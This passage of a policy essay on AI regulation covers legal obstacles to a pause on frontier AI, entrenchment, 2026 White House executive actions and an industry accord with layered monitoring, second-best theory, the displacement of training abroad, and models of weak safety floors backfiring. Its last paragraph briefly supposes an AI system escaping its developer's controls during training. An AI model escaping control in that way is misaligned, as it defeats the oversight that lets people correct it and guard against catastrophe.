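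A weaker measure isn't always safer in court. A duty to publish safety plans forces a company to speak, and in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A rule that requires plain facts, such as test results, is easier to defend than one that demands a company's views on a contested subject.

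### Property and borrowed powers

If a court finds that a rule has taken a developer's property, the developer normally gets money and the rule stays in force. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and courts sometimes treat a severe restriction as a taking. AI companies would argue that a pause did this by leaving data centres worth billions idle. But in a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building was not automatically a taking and that courts should weigh the circumstances. The government would have a good defence for a temporary pause that let companies keep selling their existing models, but a weaker one for a permanent ban that ordered them to destroy their model weights. Inspections carry a smaller risk, though an agency that promised confidentiality and then published a company's methods might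 owe compensation, because trade secrets can count as property.

Congress would have to leave many details of a licence to an agency. Under the *nondelegation doctrine*, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is a lenient test. The Supreme Court applied this test again in June 2025, when it upheld a programme that subsidises telephone and internet services.

The *major questions doctrine* is a bigger obstacle to acting without a new law. It requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic and political importance. A president might try to base a pause on the Defense Production Act of 1950, but a court would probably want something more explicit. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not authorise the president to impose tariffs, although only three of the six justices in the majority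 relied on the doctrine. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A new law that plainly authorised a pause would remove these obstacles, but it would need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Clauses that hold a weak regime in place

Other rules begin to matter only after a step has passed. The clearest example is a federal ceiling on state AI laws. Supporters of stronger rules would need 60 senators to remove it, so 41 could keep it in place. Before the ceiling, a state could have passed stronger rules without the Senate's approval.

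Trade agreements can have a similar effect. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of letting another member's company sell software. Regulators may still ask for code in a specific investigation or inspection. So Canada could probably examine an American developer's code after an accident, but making every foreign developer hand over code before entering the market would invite a complaint. Nobody has settled whether the clause covers model weights. The clause protects only companies from the other member countries, so it would not stop American officials from inspecting OpenAI. The clause matters more for a global licence, because most participating countries would be regulating foreign developers.

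Investment treaties let foreign companies claim compensation from a government before arbitrators. After Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, the Swedish company Vattenfall brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, including about €1.4 billion for Vattenfall. The phase-out went ahead, but a poorer government might have abandoned it. Leaving the treaty would not have helped quickly, because it protects existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. A small country that attracts foreign data centres with light rules could face similar claims when it tightens them, and the more data centres it has, the more it might have to pay.

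### Can one legislature bind the next?

Ceilings and investment treaties are forms of *entrenchment*, rules or arrangements that make a policy harder to change than an ordinary majority decision. Entrenchment is formal if a legal rule raises the threshold for change, as Article V does. It is practical if a majority could legally repeal the policy but would meet too much resistance. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), by Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, calls the practical kind "functional" and argues that politicians can use it to get much the same durability as formal entrenchment provides. For instance, they can pass policies that strengthen their allies or change who belongs to the political community. Levinson and Sachs ask why the law condemns formal entrenchment but mostly tolerates the practical kind.

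An audit law could become entrenched in this way, because it would create a profession of AI auditors who would lobby against repeal. They might also lobby against a pause, since it would leave them with fewer new models to examine. Supporters of the strict regime should therefore ask who would earn a living from an interim step like this, and whether the strict regime would put those people out of work.

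Congress could also try to entrench an AI law formally by including a clause that allows only a two-thirds vote to repeal it. On the orthodox view, this clause would be void because one legislature cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal it along with the rest of the law. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002) that this view has no good basis in the Constitution's text or structure, or in democratic theory. They point out that legislatures already constrain their successors in other ways, such as by making long-term contracts and taking on debt.

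John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport reply in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) that a simple majority should not be able to impose a supermajority requirement on its successors. If 51 senators could pass a law that took 67 to repeal, each side would have a strong incentive to pass such a law first. This seems to me the better argument on AI, because nobody knows which side would succeed.

A Congress friendly to the industry could use the same power to entrench a ceiling on regulation. American courts have also long endorsed the orthodox view that one legislature cannot bind a later one, so a drafter should not rely on a repeal-proof clause.

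Legislators have subtler ways to make a policy last. Stephenson lists several from earlier research, such as assigning the policy to an agency whose structure and procedures make the agency hard to redirect. This helps keep officials from drifting from the original bargain, but it doesn't stop a later legislature from rewriting the statute.

### Ways round the barriers and what they cost

Congress can approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, which makes it a *congressional-executive agreement* and avoids the two-thirds vote required for treaties. The Senate passed the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 to 38 in 1993, too few votes for a treaty. Congress also used this route for arms control when it approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers by joint resolution.

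For an AI agreement, this route would cut the number of senators needed from 67 to 60 but add a House vote. Congress could lower the Senate threshold to a simple majority by setting up a fast-track procedure in advance, as it has for trade deals. Some constitutional scholars object that the practice evades the Treaty Clause. The loss of durability is limited, because Congress can override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority.

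A president can also make some international commitments alone. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. A verified pause could hardly survive such reversals, since China would have little reason to admit inspectors in return for a promise that might last only four years.

States can pass AI laws without going through Congress. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count. California has unusual reach because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. But states cannot make treaties, and they can weaken their own laws. Colorado passed an act against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and later delayed it until at least June 2026.

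State laws also face federal opposition. On December 11, 2025, an executive order on a national policy framework told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order is listed on the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. An executive order cannot override state law by itself. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, but in June CPO Magazine quoted a software executive as saying that the proposal had not become binding law. The filibuster helps the states because 41 senators can block preemption, just as they can block a pause.

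### The White House's arrangements of 2026

Executive action is the quickest route, but a president can easily reverse it, as happened with federal reviews of frontier models. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Seventeen months later he signed a new one, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes as closely mirroring Biden's requirement. Trump's review is voluntary, though, whereas Biden's reporting requirement was compulsory.

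The new order changed a good deal before Trump signed it, and Congress did not vote on the draft or the final version. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked the text, and he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access to advanced models before release. The final version asks for about a month. A source quoted in Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Trump's adviser David Sacks had secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms while others pushed for a mandatory scheme.

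The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is dated June 2, 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Some press reports described this as 30 days before public release, which is a different deadline. Section 3 does not allow its provisions to be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Under section 5, the order creates no right to enforce it in court, so a citizen could not sue if the agencies stopped testing.

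The agencies had 60 days to design the framework and finalised it in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published it as of September 10. A coalition from the left and the right wanted it released. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), large companies had seen the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A bill in Congress would at least have had a public text that smaller developers could have argued about before it took effect.

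On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

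The accord leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The White House produced both the order and the accord within four months, while Congress passed none of the main frontier AI bills. But a company could abandon its promises without breaking a law, and the next president could revoke the order with a signature.

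The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's AI centre tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, through a process that began under Biden. Trump ended Biden's compulsory reporting but kept these tests, even though they were voluntary. The centre's technical expertise gave the new administration a reason to keep it, a modest case of practical entrenchment. The agreements probably also survived because they required little of the companies.

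### When officials have already broken one rule

Bypassing Congress may change what other constitutional rules should require. In *Foreword: System Effects and the Constitution* (2009), Vermeule applies the economists' theorem of the second best to constitutions. If several rules balance one another and officials break one, following the rest strictly may make matters worse, and breaking a second may offset the first breach.

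The legislative veto is a standard example. On a traditional reading of the Constitution, Congress makes the laws itself. During the 20th century, it gave agencies broad power to make rules, but many statutes let one chamber cancel an agency's action. The Supreme Court struck down this veto in 1983 because it bypassed the other chamber and the president. The decision enforced the Constitution's procedure for making law, but if the broad grants of power had already departed from the Constitution's design, it also removed one of the checks on that power while leaving the power with the agencies.

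This reasoning applies to the secret review framework. Agencies often have good reasons to keep security tests confidential, and when Congress has written the rules, the public can at least read the statute. If a president settles the rules with the companies instead, publishing them and reporting to Congress matter more because the usual check is missing. The hacking tests could stay classified, but there is much less reason to keep the rules secret.

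A defender of executive action can use the same argument. The Constitution does not mention the filibuster, which has made legislation harder to pass than the framers planned, so perhaps presidents should do more alone. But almost any official can find an earlier breach by someone else and call their own breach a correction. Vermeule's argument shows only that a second departure can help, not that a particular one will. An official who relies on it should have to identify the earlier breach, explain how the new measure offsets it, and give the measure up once the breach is repaired. An emergency order on frontier models that lapsed after a year unless Congress approved it would come closer to meeting those conditions than an open-ended one.

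## Compare the step with the alternatives that remain

When a legislator cannot get every part of a global licence (the common standard, the inspections and the power to refuse), enacting as many as possible can make things worse, even if every part would be desirable in the complete regime. This follows from the general theorem of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956.

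The available option that most resembles the ideal is not always the best one. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Goodin. Your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. A new silver Ford has two of its three features, yet you may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes, which has none of them. Berg (2019) gives a similar example in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*. If she wants pasta with marinara and Parmesan but has no noodles, she would rather eat a burrito with rice and beans than just the sauce and cheese. Similarly, an AI law with application forms, inspectors and a public register, but no power to reject applicants, may do less for safety than a liability rule, even though it looks more like licensing.

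Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls that the idea for the theorem came to him while he was reading about customs unions, groups of countries that drop tariffs on one another but keep them on everyone else. Suppose a country charges a $3 tariff on every pair of imported shoes. A distant supplier sells at $10 and a neighbour at $12, so shoppers buy the distant supplier's shoes for $13. If the country then forms a union with its neighbour, the neighbour's shoes cost $12 and shoppers switch to them. They save $1 a pair, but the treasury loses $3, so the country is $2 worse off on every pair it was already buying. Economists call this *trade diversion*, and it can happen even if free trade with everyone would be ideal. But people also buy more shoes at $12 than at $13, and Lipsey had proved in earlier work that this kind of gain can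 outweigh the loss.

### How the proof works

Suppose a society chooses amounts of n things, x₁ to xₙ. An *objective* F(x₁, …, xₙ) gives the value of each combination, and a *constraint* G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 picks out the combinations that the society's resources just allow. Write Fᵢ for the value that a little more of thing i adds, and Gᵢ for the resources it uses up. At the best combination,

Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every i,

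where λ is the same number each time. If value per unit of resources (Fᵢ/Gᵢ) were higher for one thing than for another, the society could gain by moving resources between them. Dividing the condition for thing i by the condition for thing n removes λ:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ.

In an ideal market, the rate at which people are willing to swap two goods equals the rate at which producers can switch from making one to making the other.

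Now suppose that something, such as a tax nobody can repeal, breaks the condition for thing 1:

F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1.

The society has to do its best with this as a second constraint. Let H stand for F₁/Fₙ − k × G₁/Gₙ, which must now equal zero, and let Hᵢ be the change in H from a little more of thing i. The conditions for the best remaining combination are

Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ for every i,

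where β and μ are again fixed numbers. The new term can appear even in the conditions for things nobody taxes, because having more of them may change how much people value thing 1 or what it costs to make. Dividing as before gives

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βGₙ + μHₙ).

This matches the ideal condition only if the new terms cancel out. Otherwise, as Lipsey and Lancaster write, the remaining ideal conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

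The terms do cancel out if the economy is *separable*, which roughly means that the market with the stuck tax does not affect the others. Lipsey accepts this exception but knows of few, if any, demonstrated real-world cases.

Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* illustrates the effect with a numerical example. Consumers value three goods equally, and the government cannot remove a 10% tax on one of them, good Y. Ideally it would tax none of the goods. But with the tax on Y in place, the best tax on good Z is 4.8%, because the tax on Y pushes shoppers away from Y and a tax on Z pushes some of them back. Abolishing an existing tax on Z leaves people worse off unless that tax is above about 9.8%, so a reformer who removed a 5% tax on Z because untaxed markets are ideal would do harm.

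The right adjustment depends on how the goods are related. In an example from the 1956 paper, a country makes one good and imports two others, but it cannot change the duty on the first import. If people use the second import together with the home-made good, the best duty on the second import is higher than the fixed duty. If the second import is a substitute for both of the other goods, its best duty is between zero and the fixed duty. If people use the two imports together, the country should subsidise the second.

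### Freedom, equality and security

Wiens, the political philosopher who developed the feasibility frontier, argues that the theorem applies to political values as well as to markets. In his model, a society has levels of freedom (f), equality (e) and security (s), each from 0 to 1. The society's value is e × f × s, which is zero if any of the three is zero. The levels must also satisfy f + e²s² = 1, so they cannot all be 1.

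The ideal society has freedom (f) of about 0.67 and equality (e) and security (s) of about 0.76 each, in the balance f = 2e²s², and its value is 0.385. Wiens then supposes that something forces the society to double freedom relative to the other two, so that f = 4e²s². Substituting this into the resource limit gives 5e²s² = 1. Freedom rises to 0.8, equality times security falls from about 0.58 to about 0.45, and the value of this second-best society is 0.358. If the society kept freedom at the ideal 0.67 under the forced balance, equality times security would be 0.41 and its value would be only 0.27.

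These numbers show the danger of copying the ideal's levels, but they illustrate the theorem poorly. Equality and security enter the model only as a product, so any pair that multiplies to 0.58 is as ideal as 0.76 each. The conditions for ideally balancing freedom with security and freedom with equality are also the same equation, f = 2e²s². A society that can't meet one therefore can't meet the other, although Wiens says it could. In Lipsey's tax example, by contrast, the government could set the tax on Z to zero but would be wrong to do so. The general proof doesn't depend on either example.

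### A cap that foreign developers can ignore

AI policy can cause something similar to trade diversion. Suppose a country caps frontier training by its own developers but cannot bind foreign ones. Investors who would have funded a training run at home may fund one abroad instead, and some researchers may move to where the funding is. This is *displacement*, the movement of a regulated activity to people or places the rule does not cover. The displacement rate, d, is the amount of extra foreign training that each unit cut at home causes.

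Foreign training might be twice as risky per unit as training at home, for example because foreign developers take fewer precautions. If one unit at home carries a risk of 1, and each unit cut at home adds 0.6 of a unit abroad, total risk changes by −1 + (0.6 × 2), a rise of 0.2. The country then gives up useful training and makes the world more dangerous. If each unit cut adds only 0.3 of a unit abroad, total risk changes by −1 + (0.3 × 2), a fall of 0.4.

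More generally, cutting one unit at home changes total risk by

−(home risk per unit) + d × (foreign risk per unit).

Risk therefore falls only if

d < (home risk per unit)/(foreign risk per unit).

The right-hand side is the break-even rate, which is 0.5 in the example. If foreign training is no riskier than home training, the break-even rate is 1, so a cap reduces total risk unless foreign developers add more training than home developers give up.

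Even below the break-even rate, displacement means the country must give up more training for the same reduction in risk. At a rate of 0.3, it has to give up 2.5 units of training to remove as much risk as one unit carries. This also changes which training runs it should stop. Under a global regime, the authority should refuse a run whose benefits are worth 0.7 of the harm it risks. If the country is acting alone and the displacement rate is 0.3, stopping that run removes only 0.4 of the risk and loses benefits worth 0.7, so the country should let it go ahead (leaving aside any benefits from the training that moves abroad). This is an instance of the theorem, since the rule that would be right under a global regime is too strict for a country acting alone.

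### How much training would move?

No country has capped frontier training, so nobody has observed the displacement rate of such a cap. The nearest well-studied case is climate policy, where economists call the problem carbon leakage. Their simulations commonly find that about 5% to 30% of the emissions a group of countries cuts reappear elsewhere. Studies of the European Union's carbon market in its early years found little sign of leakage, but permits were cheap for much of that time and the EU gave many of them free to the industries most likely to move. If AI training had a displacement rate of 30%, a cap would reduce total risk unless foreign training was more than about 3.3 times as risky per unit as the training it replaced.

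The displacement rate for AI may be higher or lower than for steel or cement. A company can rent computing power in another country much faster than it can build a steelworks there, and chips that capped developers no longer want may become cheaper for everyone else. But a government can restrict exports of the chips that a frontier training run needs. Foreign developers may also learn from models and papers that the capped companies would publish without a cap, in which case the cap could slow foreign developers down and even make the displacement rate negative.

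Estimates of the displacement rate can also be too high if they count foreign training that would have happened anyway. If a Chinese company caught up during an American pause by training the same models it would have trained without one, the displacement rate would be zero. Its catching up would still matter a great deal to anyone worried about American leadership.

The relative risk is just as uncertain. A foreign developer may be more dangerous per unit of training if its safeguards are weak, or less dangerous if it is far behind the frontier and the worst risks come only from the most capable systems. Anyone who argues that a cap would backfire should give figures for both the displacement rate and the relative risk, because neither settles the question alone.

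### Which gaps cause trouble

Lipsey and Lancaster proved that a partial reform may do harm, not that it will. Their own summary, that the second best comes "only by departing from all other optimum conditions", was too strong, as Wiens (2015) notes in *Assessing Ideal Theories*. They had shown only that meeting the other conditions is not necessarily best, so nobody can tell from theory alone whether meeting more of them would improve on the status quo. An opponent of an audit bill who cites the theorem has therefore raised a question about the bill but has not shown that it would do harm. The term "second best" can also mislead, because it means the best option left, which Wiens points out might rank 47th among all imaginable outcomes.

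In his later paper, Wiens narrows the conditions under which the warning applies. He tries two other ways of making the model society less fortunate, and neither gives a surprising result. If equality and security reduce freedom more than before, the society should have less of each, about 0.64, and keep freedom at 0.67. If equality cannot rise above 0.6, the society should raise security to 0.96 and keep the ideal balance between freedom and security. Wiens concludes that only a constraint on the balance between two values triggers the warning. The example with limited equality is weaker than he suggests, because only the product of equality and security matters in his model, so the limit leaves the society no worse off. But the algebra supports his conclusion, because a limit on one thing alone adds a new term only to that thing's optimality condition, whereas a constraint that ties several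 things together adds one to the condition for each of them.

If foreign developers will train the same amount whatever a country does, that country can still decide which training runs to stop by comparing each run's benefits with its full risk. If they train more when it trains less, it needs a different rule. This link between domestic and foreign training is not exactly the constraint Lipsey and Lancaster described, but it works the same way. The reason to doubt a domestic cap is therefore that it may increase training abroad. Other countries' refusal to join does not by itself show that the cap would do harm.

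A refusal by other countries can still make the cap less valuable. Suppose home developers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a cap would reduce this to 5%. If foreign developers pose no such danger, the cap cuts the total risk by five percentage points. If they have an independent 50% chance of causing one, it cuts the total only from 55% to 52.5%. The cap still helps, but it reduces the risk by half as much for the same burden.

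### Describe the options by what matters

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks people draw too broad a lesson from the theorem. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, he observes that the result is about ratios between things that trade off against one another. It does not show that the best achievable option differs from the ideal in every respect. He also suspects that the things in Lipsey and Lancaster's proof are not valuable in themselves. The proof needs them to be non-separable, whereas he assumes that the value of one basic good does not depend on how much there is of another.

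Schwarz shows that copying the ideal can fail even if the goods are separable. Suppose the ideal amount of something is 7 and only amounts below 6 are achievable. If its value rises and falls between 0 and 7, the best achievable amount might be 2. But if more is always better up to 7, the best achievable amount is also the closest to the ideal. Wiens describes a case of this kind, which he credits to the philosopher David Estlund. A doctor tells a patient to take an ounce each of two medicines that strengthen each other, and says that more of either is better up to that dose. If the patient can get only half an ounce of one, they should still take the full ounce of the other.

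Schwarz therefore concludes that getting as close as possible to the ideal is a sound guide if we describe the options by their intrinsically valuable features and if more of each is always better. This is less informative than it sounds, because he measures closeness by how much value each option falls short of the ideal, so the closest option is always the best one. His separability assumption is also doubtful for AI, because if a catastrophe would wipe out every benefit, the value of safety depends on how good the future would otherwise be. This objection doesn't apply to a narrower version of his rule, on which we should choose one option over another if it provides more of every good and more of each is always better.

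His advice to describe the options by their results is useful in any case. People want a lower chance of catastrophe, medical advances, prosperity and the freedom to do research, and they don't want less training for its own sake. A domestic cap resembles part of a global pause because developers at home train less. A legislator who only counts such shared features will miss displacement, which is obvious when the options are compared by their results.

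### When nobody knows which way to adjust

Comparing results takes information that legislators often lack. In *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best* (2017, first published in 1977), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that when policymakers can't tell in which direction the second-best policy departs from the ideal one, they should apply the rule that would be right under ideal conditions. He calls this lack of information *informational poverty*.

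He assumes that each further step away from the best setting does more harm than the one before. Suppose the best setting of some policy would be 0, but a distortion elsewhere that cannot be removed has moved it to either +2 or −2, with equal probability. Let the loss be the square of the distance from the best setting. Staying at 0 gives a loss of 4 in either case. Moving to +1 gives a loss of 1 if the best setting is +2 and 9 if it is −2, which averages 5. Moving to −1 gives the same average, so policymakers should stay at 0.

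Lipsey replies that this reasoning favours the status quo, whatever it is. If the present setting is 5 and the best is equally likely to be 3 or 7, the same arithmetic supports staying at 5. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct but disagree about how to use Ng's. Lipsey thinks the rule holds only if the ideal setting is already in force, while Ng thinks it holds either way.

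Ng and Lipsey disagree about what policymakers don't know. Ng is right if policymakers think the best achievable setting is equally likely to lie on either side of the ideal one, and Lipsey is right if they think it is equally likely to lie on either side of current policy. To illustrate Ng's case, suppose the ideal setting is 0, the best achievable setting is either +2 or −2, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best achievable setting. Keeping a policy at 5 then has an average loss of 29, and moving it to 0 reduces the loss to 4. Lipsey also doubts that the damage keeps accelerating. For example, once a tax is so high that nobody buys the product, raising it further does nothing. Where the damage levels off, a large change can have a lower expected loss than keeping the current policy.

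For a domestic AI cap, legislators usually know more than Ng's rule assumes. If training that moves abroad does more harm than good, displacement always favours a looser cap than a global regime would set. Legislators then know which way to adjust the cap but not how far. Ng calls this *informational scarcity*, and his later article *Theory of Third Best* accepts that telling it from informational poverty requires knowledge of the particular case. A sensible cap would be looser than a draft treaty's, provided the likely displacement rate is below the break-even rate. Legislators should not copy the treaty's limit or assume that the country must do nothing.

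### A test for a particular step

To judge a step, we first need to name the missing condition, which is the part of the strict regime that will not be in place. Wiens warns against confusing this with a false assumption behind the regime. If China will not sign a treaty, the assumption that it would sign is false, but the missing condition is that foreign developers face the same limit. They might face it without a treaty, for instance if they could not get enough chips, and a treaty would not be enough if nobody enforced it.

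The comparison also depends on whether the step needs the missing condition to work. A domestic cap depends heavily on what foreign developers do, but a duty to report accidents hardly does, because an American agency will learn about an accident in California whatever the rules are in Beijing. An audit law may instead lack the power to refuse permission, in which case a company can ignore a bad audit. In some models, a weak minimum safety standard even leads developers to take less care than they would with no rule.

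Legislators should then compare the step with doing nothing and with the other steps that could pass. Wiens and Berg disagree about whether this comparison needs an ideal. Wiens holds that once people know which feasible option is best, learning that it resembles the ideal gives them no further reason to choose it. Berg replies that comparing options two at a time, with no goal in view, can mislead. For example, dumping iron filings in the ocean might make sense as part of a plan to limit climate change, because the iron feeds plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. But if we only compared a society that dumps iron with an otherwise similar one that doesn't, we would prefer the second. Wiens has the better case for a single vote on measures whose effects are known. But a legislator who has never thought about how the parts of a pause work together may not know which effects to look for.

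Lipsey recommends that advisers work with narrower goals than the welfare of the whole community, such as cutting a given amount of pollution as cheaply as possible. In AI, such a goal might be getting accident reports to an agency within a day. Narrower goals make policies easier to compare, but a goal that is too narrow can hide side effects. If the goal is to reduce training in the United States, a domestic cap will look like a success even if the training moves abroad.

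The table below compares four options, using invented numbers. Training at home carries 100 units of risk, and the same amount of training abroad carries twice as much. An audit law would cut the risk of home training by 10% and move no training abroad. A cap would halve home training, but 60% of the training it cut would move abroad. Adding limits on chip exports would reduce that share to 30%.

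| Option | Change in risk at home | Change in risk abroad | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit law | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Cap alone | −50 | +60 | +10 |
| Cap with limits on chip exports | −50 | +30 | −20 |

The zeros for doing nothing stand for the risk the world would face anyway, with existing state laws in force and foreign training continuing to grow.

The cap alone looks more like a pause than the audit law does, but it is the only option that is worse than doing nothing. Combined with export limits, it removes the most risk of the four options, even though a global pause with inspectors in every country might not need export limits. The combination also requires a much larger sacrifice than the audit law, since the country gives up half its frontier training to remove ten more units of risk. A legislator who accepts that trade should insist on both measures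 in the same bill. If the export limits cannot pass, the audit law is the better choice on these numbers, even for someone who wants a pause.

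## Predict how developers will respond to a partial rule

Developers may cut back their other safety work after an audit law passes, and a legislator who expects the law to reduce risk by 10% is assuming that they won't. A developer might stop running tests that it thinks somebody else now has to run, or redesign a model so that the law no longer covers it. If the reaction is strong enough, the rule *backfires*, meaning that safety ends up lower than it would have been with no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows mathematically that this can happen even if everyone obeys the rule.

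### A floor that lowers safety

Their model has three players. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and a regulator sets the minimum safety that each company must reach. The players move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
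3. The developer makes the system safe to some level and pays for it.
4. The specialist can make it safer still, pays for the improvement and sells the product.

If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, as if safety were all that customers paid for. Let x be the safety the developer adds and y the safety the specialist adds. Each company's cost is the square of what it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If they split the revenue equally, then

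developer's earnings = ½(x + y) − x²

specialist's earnings = ½(x + y) − y².

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, because the developer can leave the work to the specialist. Without the floor, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that neglects safety loses revenue. With the floor, the specialist has to make up any shortfall. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist pays 0.49², or about 0.240, to reach the floor alone. It receives 0.245 and so earns about 0.005, which is still better than walking away. The developer earns 0.245 for doing nothing.

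By the same reasoning, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 becomes the final level of safety, and the result is worse than having no rule. A developer that adds nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 if the floor is above 0.375. A specialist working alone can reach a floor f without losing money if f² is no more than ½f, so f can be at most 0.50. The loss is greatest just above 0.375, where safety falls by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer does better by ignoring the floor, and nothing changes.

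These limits depend on the equal split. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor backfires under any fixed split that gives both companies a share, but the range of such floors is narrower if the developer's share is small. If the developer gets 20% of the revenue, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire. In their own example, the floor is 0.49 and the companies bargain after the regulator announces it. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue. It then adds 0.245, almost as much as before, and earns 0.37, while the specialist earns nothing. Safety still falls to 0.49, but the floor here mainly moves money from the specialist to the developer.

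### Floors on both companies

The regulator can do much better by setting a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist. Each company then adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5. Safety doubles to 1, and each company earns 0.25, a third more than without regulation.

The companies could not get this result by promising each other to add 0.5. Once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The developer would then be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the deal, so it would refuse. A legal floor works as a *commitment device* because it stops the specialist from backing out, which makes the deal worth accepting.

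| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The third row follows from the same formulas. A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety, because the developer has to contribute just enough to keep the specialist from dropping out. A weak floor on the specialist can still backfire if the developer's own floor is small. For example, with floors of 0.05 for the developer and 0.45 for the specialist, the developer adds just 0.05 and safety falls to 0.45.

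Laufer and colleagues suggest that the value of commitment may explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. But in three of the model's four regulated cases, including the one where regulation lowers safety, the developer earns more than it would without regulation. A legislator therefore shouldn't treat a developer's support for a bill as evidence that the bill will work.

### Which bills should worry about this?

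Customers also pay for performance, so Laufer and colleagues study a version in which companies invest in both performance and safety. They solved 49,686 of these games by computer and again found that weak floors aimed mainly at the specialist can backfire. In one example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields.

The model assumes that everyone follows the rules. A specialist that has to reach a safety floor of 0.49 alone earns about 0.005 by complying, but it would earn 0.0625 by ignoring the law and adding only 0.25. If the developer had added nothing because it expected the specialist to comply, safety would fall to 0.25, half the unregulated level. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) relaxes this assumption in a related model of how openly developers release their systems, where the developer weighs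 the penalty and decides how far to comply.

The Laufer model also leaves out competition. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider selling to several competing firms and finds that a weak safety floor on those firms does not backfire. This is partly because, even without a rule, each firm has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the provider leaves undone, whereas the specialist in the Laufer model adds a fixed amount to whatever the developer has done. A floor below the firms' target changes nothing, because the provider could already count on them to fill the gap. However, Tsoy warns that strict floors cut profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

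Both models omit catastrophic harm, which is what supporters of a pause care about most. Customers may pay for a screening tool that gives better advice, but most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not customers. The specialist also has little power to prevent a catastrophe, because testing its own product can't stop the underlying system from escaping its developer's controls during training. A floor on specialists is therefore nearly useless against dangers like this, whether or not it backfires.

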